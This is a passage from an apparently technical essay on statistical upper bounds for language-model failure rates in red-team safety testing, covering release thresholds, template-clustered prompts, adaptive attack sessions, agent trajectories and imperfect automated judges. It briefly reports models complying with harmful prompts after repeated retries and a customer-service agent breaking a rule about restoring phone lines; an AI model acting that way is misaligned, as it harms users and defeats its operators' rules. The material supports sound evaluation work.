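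At 100 trials, coverage typically differs from 95% by 1.7 percentage points for Clopper-Pearson, 1.0 for mid-P and 0.8 for Wilson (root mean square over all failure rates).

Agresti and Coull offer no evidence for their guess that people read "95%" as average coverage. That interpretation suits a regulator who reads hundreds of bounds and wants to know how many are wrong, but it suits a hospital less well when it is deciding whether to deploy one model based on one bound.

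The claim that true rates vary between problems is better supported, since models, languages and types of attack all differ. But the rates have to vary widely enough for high and low coverage to balance. With 300 trials, the one-sided 95% mid-P bound has coverage below 95% at true rates from 0.76% to 0.99%. If a developer's models had rates spread evenly over that range, average coverage would be 92.8%, however many models the developer tested. If the rates were spread evenly from 0.76% to 1.36%, the average would be 95.4%. Few developers could keep every model within the narrower range, so the claim is reasonable for a series of different models. It fails for repeated tests of the same model, whose rate doesn't change.

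### Which failure rates the average includes

As in Agresti and Gottard's study, equal weighting gives rates below 1% only 1% of the weight. Agresti and Coull also tried a bell-shaped weighting centered on 50% and a skewed one with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5%, and reported similar results for both. The skewed weighting is a beta distribution with parameters 3.5 and 31.5, which puts just 0.14% of its weight below 1%. Average coverage under this weighting is therefore even less informative about well-defended models than under equal weighting, although the skewed weighting may look closer to red teaming.

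At rates below 1%, the upper bounds of both methods have average coverage well above 95%. Clopper-Pearson exceeds 95% by more, which strengthens the case against it if methods are judged by how close their coverage is to 95%. Agresti and Coull call mid-P reasonable, especially for someone who worries that p may be very close to 0 or 1.

Agresti (2001) later suggested, in *Exact inference for categorical data*, that it may be enough for coverage to average at least 95% and rarely fall more than about 2 percentage points below that. With 300 trials and true failure rates from 0 to 1%, the two-sided mid-P interval nearly meets this standard, since its coverage falls below 93% only at rates above 0.99%. The one-sided mid-P bound does worse, with coverage below 93% at rates from 0.76% to 0.88%, which is 12% of that range. Whether 12% counts as "rarely" depends on which failure rates a developer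 expects its models to have.

### Simulated language-model evaluations

The same question about weighting applies to the main study of intervals for language-model evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions each, with 200 at every size. For each of the 80,000 data sets, they computed several kinds of interval at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice.

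The Bayesian intervals were certain to do well in this simulation because it drew the true rates from the same prior that the intervals assume. A 95% Bayesian interval contains 95% of the posterior probability for every possible count, so when the priors match, average coverage must be 95% at any sample size. To test the intervals with a wrong prior, Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with accuracies drawn from three narrower distributions, with means of 17%, 50% and 83%, and with accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small data sets, but this effect shrank fairly quickly as the data sets grew.

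The closest any of these tests comes to a failure rate of 1% is 5%, at the fixed accuracy of 95%. At a 5% failure rate, a run of 100 trials has no failures only 0.6% of the time, compared with 37% at a 1% rate. The simulations therefore include few runs without failures, which are the runs for which a red team most needs an interval.

Replacing Clopper-Pearson with a uniform prior, as recommended, makes almost no difference to an upper bound, because it has the same effect as adding one trial without a failure.

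### A release threshold fixes the rate that matters

Agresti still prefers exact methods when an analyst must guarantee the stated level of coverage, as in drug approval or a lawsuit. A rule for releasing a model also falls under the exception Gillibert and colleagues make for fixed thresholds.

Suppose a developer releases a model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below a set threshold. The worst mistake is to release a model whose true rate is at or above the threshold. Among such models, the one most likely to pass has a rate exactly at the threshold, so its chance of passing is the largest possible risk of a wrong release. Coverage at other rates has no bearing on this figure. With 300 trials, the risks are:

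| Threshold | Clopper-Pearson passes with | Risk of a wrong release | Mid-P passes with | Risk of a wrong release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | No possible result | 0% | No failures | 9.0% |
| 1% | No failures | 4.9% | No failures | 4.9% |
| 1.5% | No failures | 1.1% | At most 1 failure | 6.0% |
| 2% | At most 1 failure | 1.7% | At most 2 failures | 6.0% |

Clopper-Pearson and mid-P give the same decisions at a threshold of 1%. At the other thresholds, the mid-P risk exceeds 5% in every test of a model whose true failure rate equals the threshold. Better coverage at failure rates that are irrelevant to the decision doesn't offset this.

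The table also shows a weakness of Clopper-Pearson. Its risk is 4.9% at one threshold and 1.1% at another, although the stated level is 95% at both. The guarantee adds caution that nobody chose, and the amount depends on where the threshold falls between two possible bounds.

Much of this waste disappears if the evaluator chooses the number of trials to suit the threshold. At a threshold of 2%, Clopper-Pearson allows two failures once the test has 313 prompts, and the risk of a wrong release is then 4.97%. Adding 13 prompts to a 300-prompt test therefore gives the same pass rule as mid-P at 300 and keeps the guarantee. A threshold of 0.8% requires a larger increase, because even a test with no failures needs 373 prompts to pass under Clopper-Pearson. If experts write the attacks by hand, 73 extra prompts may be a serious burden.

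### When overstating safety costs more than overstating risk

If the upper bound on a model's failure rate is too low, a developer may release a dangerous model to millions of people. If it is too high, the developer may delay an acceptable model or pay for more testing. Mid-P intervals lead to the first error more often than Clopper-Pearson intervals and to the second less often, so the case for guaranteed coverage often depends on how much worse the first error is.

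With the 2% threshold again and 300 trials, suppose that unacceptable models fail 2% of the time and acceptable ones 0.5%. Clopper-Pearson passes 55.7% of the acceptable models and 1.7% of the unacceptable ones, while mid-P passes 80.9% and 6.0%. The methods give different results only when a test has exactly two failures, which is 5.8 times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unacceptable one. If the two kinds of model are equally common, mid-P has the lower expected loss unless a wrong release is more than 5.8 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If acceptable models are nine times as common, that figure rises to 52.

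A ratio above 52 is plausible for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but not for one that occasionally gives a rude answer. The argument that one error is worse than the other therefore supports the stricter rule only for some hazards. It doesn't support Clopper-Pearson specifically, because the evaluator can be equally cautious by raising the confidence level of a mid-P bound. In this example, a 99% mid-P bound is 1.98% after one failure and above 2% after two, so it leads to the same decisions as the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound. Readers can see this caution in the stated level, whereas they can't tell from a 95% Clopper-Pearson bound that the risk at this threshold is only 1.7%. They still need to know that the 99% is approximate and that the mid-P bound can be wrong in almost 2% of tests.

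Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the upper bound more than switching from mid-P to Clopper-Pearson does. After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% mid-P bound is 0.76%. Raising the level to 99% increases it to 1.30%, while switching to Clopper-Pearson at 95% increases it to 0.99%.

Another argument for a guarantee is that it limits the developer's choice of method. A developer that wants its model to look safe has a reason to prefer smaller upper bounds, and a requirement of "close to 95% on average" allows several methods. After the same clean run, the Wilson, mid-P and Jeffreys bounds range from 0.89% down to 0.64%, and each method has defenders who cite its average coverage. Requiring at least 95% coverage at every failure rate rules out all three and leaves the developer no bound below Clopper-Pearson's 0.99%. But a regulator or an industry standard could also remove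 this choice by prescribing mid-P before testing begins, so the argument is strongest where nobody outside the company sets the method.

### Averaging only between neighboring drops

With average coverage, good coverage at a failure rate of 40% can make up for poor coverage at 0.8%, whereas guaranteed coverage must hold at every rate. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) proposes a standard between the two.

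Requiring a method to reach its stated coverage only on average is too weak, because choosing the shortest intervals that meet this requirement can give absurd results. With ten trials, the best 90% interval by this rule runs from 34.45% to 65.55% whether there are 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 failures. A stricter rule divides the range of possible failure rates into equal parts and requires the right average coverage within each. The same fault can appear when there are few parts, but as their number grows, the best intervals become indistinguishable from Clopper-Pearson.

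Their own standard takes its ranges from the saw-tooth itself. Write U(x) for a one-sided upper bound after x failures and C(p) for its coverage at rate p. Coverage drops whenever p passes one of the bounds and then climbs until the next. The bounds are locally correct if coverage averages at least 1 − α over every such climb:

1 / (U(x) − U(x − 1)) × ∫ C(p) dp ≥ 1 − α, with the integral taken from U(x − 1) to U(x)

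This condition must hold for every x from 1 to n. The average excludes failure rates below U(0), where 100% coverage would raise it. A two-sided interval is locally correct if its upper and lower limits each pass the corresponding one-sided test.

Clopper-Pearson passes because its coverage never falls below the stated level. Garthwaite and colleagues prove that mid-P passes for up to 200 trials and for any one-sided α between 0.0001 and 0.1, a range that includes all the usual levels. The Wilson, Jeffreys, Agresti-Coull and textbook intervals fail.

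For a safety bound, it matters where they fail. With 300 trials, the one-sided 95% bounds for zero and one failure enclose the lowest climb:

| Method | Bound after no failures | Bound after 1 failure | Average coverage between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.99% | 1.57% | 97.6% |
| Wilson | 0.89% | 1.48% | 96.8% |
| Mid-P | 0.76% | 1.36% | 95.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0.64% | 1.30% | 93.6% |

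Wilson's upper bound comfortably passes here. Garthwaite and colleagues note that it is somewhat conservative at low rates and has poor coverage near 100%. At low failure rates, the Wilson interval's poor coverage therefore comes from its lower limit, which a safety claim doesn't use. The Jeffreys bound fails in the range red teams care about most.

The proof for mid-P covers tests of up to 200 trials, fewer than in the running example. Garthwaite and colleagues stopped there because they see little reason to replace Clopper-Pearson in larger tests, where its excess coverage becomes negligible. That is true at moderate failure rates, but after a test with no failures, the mid-P bound is about 23% lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound however large the test is. The average of 95.4% in the table was calculated directly for 300 trials and doesn't depend on the proof, but it covers only one climb.

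Garthwaite and colleagues also constructed the optimal locally correct (OLC) method, whose intervals have the smallest expected length, averaged over all true rates, of any locally correct method with up to 200 trials. To find the upper bounds, they set U(n) to 1 and choose U(n − 1) so that average coverage between the two is exactly 1 − α. They then work down to U(0) in the same way, and find the lower bounds by mirroring the procedure. With every true rate from 0 to 1 weighted equally, the two-sided 95% intervals at 50 trials average 21.3 percentage points for OLC, 21.5 for mid-P and 23.1 for Clopper-Pearson. After 50 trials with no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bounds are 4.3% for OLC, 4.5% for mid-P and 5.8% for Clopper-Pearson, so OLC gains little over mid-P.

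For any number of trials and at every true rate, the coverage of mid-P's one-sided bound is at least as close to the stated level as that of any other method that uses no random numbers and never lowers the bound as failures increase. With any such method, the probability of a false bound at a given rate can only be 0, P(X ≤ 0), P(X ≤ 1) and so on. A count k gives a false mid-P bound when the average of P(X ≤ k − 1) and P(X ≤ k) is below α, which is the case exactly when P(X ≤ k) is the closer of the two to α. Mid-P's probability of a false bound is therefore always the available value closest to α.

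Judging a bound by how close its error rate is to the intended 5% gives equal weight to deviations above and below 5%, though. At a true failure rate of 0.8% with 300 trials, a bound can be false either 9% of the time or never. The mid-P bound is false 9% of the time, because 9% is 4 percentage points from 5%, while 0% is 5 points away. Someone who thinks overstating safety is the worse error would choose 0%. Garthwaite and colleagues prefer OLC for a different reason. They think methods that meet a given coverage standard should be compared by interval length.

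Local correctness suits a developer that tests many models with somewhat different failure rates, since good coverage near 40% can no longer offset poor coverage near 1%. It doesn't help with a fixed release threshold, because the decision then depends on coverage at a single rate rather than an average.

### Pooling many evaluations

Armitage and Berry favor the mid-P value because average behavior matters most when someone combines results. They follow George Barnard, an early advocate of the mid-P value, who recommended it for combining a data set with other evidence and the ordinary P-value for judging a data set alone.

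The ordinary tail probability is a problem when results are averaged over many tests, because averaging reduces its random variation but not its upward bias. With 300 trials and a true rate of 1%, the bias is 0.08. It can't be seen in a single test, because the tail probability varies by about 0.29 from test to test. In the average of 100 tests, the random variation shrinks to about 0.03, and the bias is almost three times as large.

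The effect can be large for runs with no failures. Suppose ten laboratories each send a model 300 prompts from the same source, see no failures and publish only a tail probability for each candidate rate. Fisher's method multiplies the logarithm of each tail probability by −2 and adds the results. For ten tests at the 5% level, it excludes a candidate rate if the total exceeds 31.4. The combined upper bound is 0.52% with ordinary tail probabilities and 0.29% with mid-P values, although Fisher's cutoff is only approximate for mid-P values. Barnard proposed judging sums of mid-P values by a normal approximation. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues derived limits for these sums that hold exactly, so pooling with mid-P values can still guarantee coverage.

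Both combined bounds are much too high in this case. If the laboratories publish their counts, anyone can add them to get 3,000 trials with no failures, which gives a Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.10% and a mid-P bound of 0.08%. Mid-P therefore helps most in pooling when the tests measure different rates or the original counts are missing.

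## What counts as one trial: repeated answers, related prompts and fixed prompt sets

The Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.10% for the ten laboratories holds only if their 3,000 prompts are independent trials. If all ten laboratories sent the same 300 prompts at temperature 0, the model would give nearly the same answers each time. Nine of the ten tests would then add almost no information, and the bound should stay at 0.99%. Counting every answer as a trial would make the bound about ten times too low, whereas choosing mid-P over Clopper-Pearson lowers it by 23%.

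### Unequal rates and dependent trials

The binomial formula behind both methods assumes equal rates and independent trials. Unequal rates alone are a minor problem. If an evaluator uses a fixed list of prompts, each with its own failure rate qᵢ, and the answers are independent, the chance of a clean run (one with no failures) is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). For a given average rate p, this product is largest when all the rates are equal, and it then equals (1 − p)ⁿ. Unequal rates therefore make a clean run less likely than the binomial formula implies, so the usual upper bound still holds for the average rate. For example, if 3 of 300 prompts always fail and the others never do, the average rate is 1% and a clean run is impossible.

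For other counts, *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) shows that the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval keeps its coverage for the average rate of independent trials, but that the one-sided bounds sometimes fall slightly short. It also lists papers that had claimed otherwise. The upper bound can fall short when nearly every trial fails. With two trials, the 95% upper bound after one failure is 97.468%. If one prompt always fails and the other fails 94.94% of the time, the average rate is 97.470%, just above that bound, and coverage is 94.94%. The bound holds at the low failure counts of a red-team test. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) gives a formula for the tightest one-sided bound that is valid at every count.

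Dependence between trials is far more harmful. If failures cluster, runs with no failures are more common than the binomial formula implies, and both methods give upper bounds that are too low.

### One prompt answered many times

An evaluator may want to know how often one particular prompt fails when sent repeatedly. Nazeri and colleagues, in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the Clopper-Pearson interval to this problem. They fix the prompt, so chance enters only through the model's random choice of words. If every answer starts in a new conversation with the same settings, the answers are independent and share one failure rate, which fits the binomial model about as well as any test of a language model can. That failure rate can change with the settings. In their example, the same prompt produced no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature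 1.0.

For a single prompt, Nazeri and colleagues can also find a lower limit on the failure rate that doesn't depend on a confidence level. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Their algorithm searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Any it misses could only increase the total, so the sum can't exceed the true rate as long as the judge labels the answers correctly. The method can therefore prove that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

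If one prompt gets 300 answers without a failure, the upper bound of 0.99% applies to that prompt alone. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly warns psychology researchers against counting a language model's repeated answers as separate participants. The answers may be independent draws from one model's output, but counting them this way inflates the sample size and makes the intervals too narrow.

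To see how answers and prompts combine, let q be the failure rate of one prompt and p the average of q over the source of prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of an outcome into two parts. For an outcome that is either a failure or not, this gives

p(1 − p) = variance of q between prompts + average of q(1 − q)

The last term comes from variation among answers to the same prompt. If an evaluator draws prompts at random and takes one answer from each, the binomial formula already includes both terms, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how large each is. Taking more answers per prompt reduces only the last term.

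Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. With one answer to each of 300 random prompts, both models have a 4.9% chance of producing no failures. With ten answers to each prompt, that chance falls to less than one in a trillion for model A but stays at 4.9% for model B. An evaluator who saw no failures in 3,000 answers and counted them as 3,000 trials would report an upper bound of 0.10%, a tenth of model B's true rate. Counting each prompt as one trial gives a bound of 0.99%. Its guarantee holds for both models and for anything between them, because the chance that a prompt passes all ten times is never higher than the chance that it passes the first time.

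The same 0.99% is also the upper limit for a larger rate, the chance that a new prompt fails at least once in ten answers. This rate matters when attackers can retry. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined 454 prompt-model pairs in which the model had complied at least once. The median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two, and in 69% of the pairs it complied within five. These figures leave out prompts that fail so rarely that no failure appeared in the sampling.

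The same study found that a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, which is a good reason to repeat answers when a team wants to know which prompts are dangerous. These errors don't bias the overall rate if the evaluator draws the prompts at random. But failures and trials must be counted in the same unit, and it is unclear whether they are when a developer samples several answers to each prompt and then counts failing prompts, as Anthropic did in reporting 4 of 328 for Claude 2.

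### Prompts built from templates

A red team often writes one attack, such as a role-play story that hides a harmful request, and produces many versions of it. Suppose the 300 prompts consist of 30 templates with ten paraphrases each, and none causes a failure. If all 300 are independent, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.99%. If the paraphrases of a template always give the same result, the test has only 30 trials, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. The corresponding mid-P bounds are 0.76% and 7.4%.

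A model doesn't always respond the same way to paraphrases of a prompt. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a data set that starts from 2,000 harmless prompts and groups them with close paraphrases to measure how often a model accepts one wording and refuses another. The appropriate bound therefore usually lies between 0.99% and 9.5%, depending on the intra-cluster correlation ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. This correlation is 0 if sharing a template makes no difference and 1 if all the prompts in a template succeed or fail together.

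With m prompts per template, the variance of the observed failure rate exceeds the binomial variance by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from the variance of one template's total. If each of the template's m outcomes has variance v and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is the sum of m terms equal to v and m(m − 1) terms equal to ρv, one for each ordered pair. That sum is mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Independent outcomes would give mv, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of prompts, n, by the design effect gives an effective sample size. Kaur calculates that ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9, so 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones.

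The design effect describes variance, but a bound after a clean run depends on the probability of seeing no failures at all. The beta-binomial model provides this probability. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The average rate is then p and the correlation is ρ. The chance that none of a template's m prompts fails is

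b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

Raising the chance of no failures on one template to the 30th power gives the chance of no failures across 30 templates. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance across all 30 is 5%, or 10% with mid-P weighting.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Clopper-Pearson bound with that size | Beta-binomial bound | Beta-binomial bound with mid-P weighting |
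|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.76% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.88% | 1.42% | 1.09% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.74 | 39 | 7.4% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 7.4% |

Even when the correlation between prompts from the same template is 0.1, ignoring it lowers the bound by 0.43 percentage points, from 1.42% to 0.99%, while mid-P weighting lowers it by 0.33 points. At higher correlations, choosing between Clopper-Pearson and mid-P matters much less than accounting for the templates.

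The beta distribution is also an assumption, but it matters less. If most templates never failed and the rest all shared one failure rate, a correlation of 0.1 would give a bound of 1.54% instead of 1.42%.

Kaur objects to putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number and matches only the variance. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary interval for the actual counts alongside an interval from a beta-binomial or similar model.

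Survey statisticians make the substitution anyway. SAS's manual *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* describes a 1998 method by Korn and Graubard that replaces n with an effective sample size and adjusts for the survey's limited degrees of freedom. The CDC uses this method to decide which survey percentages are reliable enough to publish, and reports that it works well for proportions near 0 and 1 and is generally conservative. In the table, the substitution is also more conservative than the beta-binomial model, giving higher bounds, but neither approach has the Clopper-Pearson guarantee.

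An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can keep the guarantee by counting each template as one trial and reporting an upper bound of 9.5%. The chance that a template passes with all ten paraphrases is no higher than the chance that it passes with a given one, so the bound holds however the results within a template depend on each other. The templates themselves must still be independent draws from the source.

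### A clean run cannot reveal the correlation

To estimate ρ, an evaluator checks whether failures are concentrated in a few templates. A run with no failures gives the evaluator nothing to check, so every value of ρ from 0 to 1 is compatible with the data. A bootstrap that resamples whole templates still gives an interval of zero width. Dinu and Zeba warn of this in *CORTEX* (2026), where they apply the method to attacks on coding agents.

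A Bayesian model can supply the missing information about clustering, but only from its prior. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations in which questions came in clusters. Intervals that ignored the clusters had the wrong coverage, as did the textbook interval corrected for clustering when samples were small. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size, but the simulation drew its data from that model's own prior, which implies an average within-cluster correlation ρ of about 0.6. After a real test with no failures, the accuracy of the reported bound would depend heavily on whether that figure suits the prompts.

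Other data give a better estimate of ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can predict the effect of clustering. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, turns school math problems into templates with many variants. For a small math model, pilot data gave a ρ of 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems as ten variants of each of ten templates, the score's standard deviation was 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 when each problem came from a different template. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score in only 51% of draws. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, and widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other questions, raised it to about 93%.

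The correlation can also be small. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical ρ between tasks from one repository was about 0.04. Qiu found that the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. But ρ varied between systems, and Qiu warns that it depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

A red team could estimate ρ from an older or weaker model that fails often enough. But new safety training that blocks whole families of attacks may leave the remaining failures more clustered than before, so the evaluator should report the bound for several values of ρ. Adding templates reduces uncertainty more than adding paraphrases. Qiu calculates that, with a correlation of 0.74, going from five to ten variants per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

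### Runs and tasks in a test of an agent

The same problem arises when an AI agent attempts each task several times. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) analyzed 456 recorded runs of an agent handling telephone customers' problems, four for each of 114 tasks. One rule, which applied in all 456 runs, allowed the agent at most one tool call (a request to an outside program) per message. The agent never broke this rule.

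Huang counts each task as one trial and gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.6% for the violation rate. Counting each run as a trial would give 0.66%, which Huang calls optimistic because the four runs of a task are related. (The 0.66% comes from the rule of three, and the exact bound is 0.65%.) The mid-P bounds would be 2.0% by task and 0.50% by run. Counting runs instead of tasks lowers the bound by a factor of four, while using mid-P instead of Clopper-Pearson lowers it by about a quarter.

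The number of trials also depends on how often the agent had a chance to break the rule. Another rule in Huang's analysis forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after seeing that the customer's contract has ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of 456 runs (6.6%). But the situation arose in only 32 runs, so the violation rate among those runs was 94%.

A result with no failures can mislead in the same way. A third rule requires the agent to read a line's record before restoring the line, and the agent never broke this rule in the 83 runs where it applied. Even if those runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.5%, not 0.65%. Each task had only four runs, so the 83 runs must come from at least 21 tasks. If they came from exactly 21, counting each task as one trial would give an upper bound of 13%.

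### Fixed prompt sets

Many teams run a fixed list of prompts instead of drawing new ones from a source. If a team runs every prompt on its list once and wants to know only how many of the recorded answers were failures, the count has no sampling error and the team doesn't need an interval.

If the team wants to know how the model would do on the same list a second time, the prompts are fixed and only the answers can change. Wang considers it appropriate to ignore variation between questions only when the goal is to measure performance on those particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Using results from 22 language models, NIST compared intervals for accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and on similar questions in general. The ordinary interval was wider than necessary for the first purpose but valid for the second. Some pairs of models differed significantly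 on the benchmark's own questions but not in general.

If a run of 300 prompts produces no failures, the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.99% is also valid for the average failure rate on that list, because a run with no failures is less likely when rates differ between prompts than when every prompt has the same average rate. At temperature 0, the bound is far too conservative for that average, since a second run would nearly repeat the first.

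A team may also test only part of a list. Suppose it has 1,000 prompts, chooses 300 at random without repeats and sees no failures. Assume that each prompt has one fixed outcome, and let D be the number of the 1,000 that would fail. All D of them must be among the 700 untested prompts, which has probability

700/1000 × 699/999 × 698/998 × … (D factors)

If D of the 1,000 prompts in a fixed set would produce a failure, the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the probability that a random sample of 300 includes none of them. That probability is 5.7% for D = 8 and 4.0% for D = 9, so when the sample has no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. The mid-P bound is 6 in 1,000.

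The hypergeometric bound is lower than the binomial 0.99% because the team already knows the outcome for 300 of the 1,000 prompts. The difference shrinks as the list gets longer, and for 300 prompts from a list of 10,000, the bound is 97 in 10,000, or 0.97%. For two-sided intervals, *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives a method for exact intervals with the smallest possible average size, and software to compute them.

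Finite lists matter for templates too. In Qiu's study, predictions of the extra variation from clustering were off by 13% to 35% when the calculation left out the share of available templates or repositories in each draw.

The hypergeometric bound covers only the 1,000 prompts on the list, and the recorded count covers only the answers already given. To generalize to other prompts, the team has to assume that its list is a random sample from some wider source. The 300 tested prompts are then also a random sample from that source, and the binomial bound of 0.99% applies to it.

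### An adaptive session is one trial

In an adaptive red-team session, a person or program reads each answer and uses it to choose the next prompt, so the prompts are not independent and their chances of success differ. Kaur therefore counts a session as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts in it. Dinu and Zeba count automated attacks the same way, and add that each attack needs a fixed budget and that results with different budgets are not comparable. A failure is a session in which the attack succeeds, and p is the chance of success for a new session with the same budget and the same kind of attacker.

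Under this definition, the number of trials is often very small. If a team runs 20 sessions of 15 prompts each and no attack succeeds, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 13.9%. Counting the 300 prompts as trials would give 0.99%, but that figure does not bound any rate the team measured. After a single session with no successful attack, the bound is 95%, so one session alone rules out very little.

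The sessions must also be independent of one another. Kaur requires each one to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. If five testers run four sessions each and reuse what they learn, it is safest to count each tester as one trial. With five trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 45%.

A single session can still be strong evidence about which of two kinds of model the team is testing. In an example from Kaur, an attack method succeeds in 90% of sessions against a dangerous model and in 10% against an acceptable one. One unsuccessful session divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. With a fixed set of prompts and failure rates of 0.1% for the dangerous model and 0.05% for the acceptable one, the same reduction would take about 4,400 trials without a failure.

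The result depends on both success rates. If the method also succeeded in 85% of sessions against acceptable models, one unsuccessful session would reduce the odds by only a third. To measure the 90% rate, a team has to try the method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them.

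## Grading errors and results chosen after the fact

Even when trials are independent, a Clopper-Pearson bound limits only the rate at which the judge flags outputs. If the judge catches 80% of failures and never flags a safe output, 300 trials with no flags give an upper bound of 0.99% on the flag rate and 1.24% on the failure rate. The bound also assumes that the team fixed the number of trials, the prompts and the interval method before seeing any results.

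### From flagged outputs to failures

Let r be the rate at which the judge flags outputs, and let p now be the rate of real failures. The judge's sensitivity s is the probability that it flags a real failure. Its specificity is the probability that it passes a safe output, and its false-alarm rate f is 1 minus the specificity. A flag can come from a failure that the judge catches or from a safe output that it flags by mistake, so

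r = s p + f (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this relation to show that one judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, both systems fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, it is expected to flag 46% of one system's outputs and 60% of the other's.

If the judge never raises a false alarm, the flag rate r equals s p, where s is the judge's sensitivity and p is the true failure rate. Dividing an upper bound on r by s then gives an upper bound on p. For 300 trials without a flag, a sensitivity of 80% raises the Clopper-Pearson bound from 0.99% to 1.24% and the mid-P bound from 0.76% to 0.96%. This correction changes the bound about as much as the choice between the two methods does. With a sensitivity of 50%, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 1.99%. These bounds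 remain valid if the judge does raise false alarms, because r is then larger than s p.

The sensitivity is usually an estimate. Suppose people have identified 50 failures and the judge flags 40 of them. An evaluator can combine a 97.5% lower bound on the sensitivity, 66.3%, with a 97.5% upper bound on the flagged rate, 1.22%. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.84%. Each of the two bounds is wrong less than 2.5% of the time, so the result holds at least 95% of the time. In the table, the judge always catches 80% of the labelled failures:

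| Labelled failures | Lower bound on sensitivity | Bound on p after no flags in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.4% | 2.75% |
| 50 | 66.3% | 1.84% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 1.66% |

The calculation assumes that the labelled failures are a random sample of those the tested model would produce. A well-defended model produces very few, so evaluators tend to use failures from weaker models, which a judge may detect at a different rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured s − f for judges of exam answers. On biology questions, one judge's s − f was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. When Fiedler applied a single correction to both models in such a case, the corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

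Evaluators could instead read a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed. But to show that fewer than 0.1% of these are harmful, they would have to read about 3,000 and find no harmful ones, which is as many as they would need to read without an automated judge. In a test of 300 prompts, they can read every output.

### False alarms at low failure rates

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity s of 80% and a false-alarm rate f of 1%, and the model's true failure rate p is 0.1%. The judge flags 1.08% of outputs, almost eleven times the true rate. Only 3.9% of tests with 300 trials would have no flags, compared with 74.1% under a perfect judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The flagged rate is too high when p is below f/(f + 1 − s), which is 4.8% here, and too low when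 p is above it.

Solving the relation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

With this judge, three flags in 300 give an estimate of zero, and no flags give −1.3%. Lee and colleagues build an interval around the corrected estimate from its approximate variance,

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe outputs and failures that people have labelled. When p is small, the last term almost vanishes and the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate dominates. If 200 labelled safe outputs are the basis for f, that term alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 16,000 labelled outputs.

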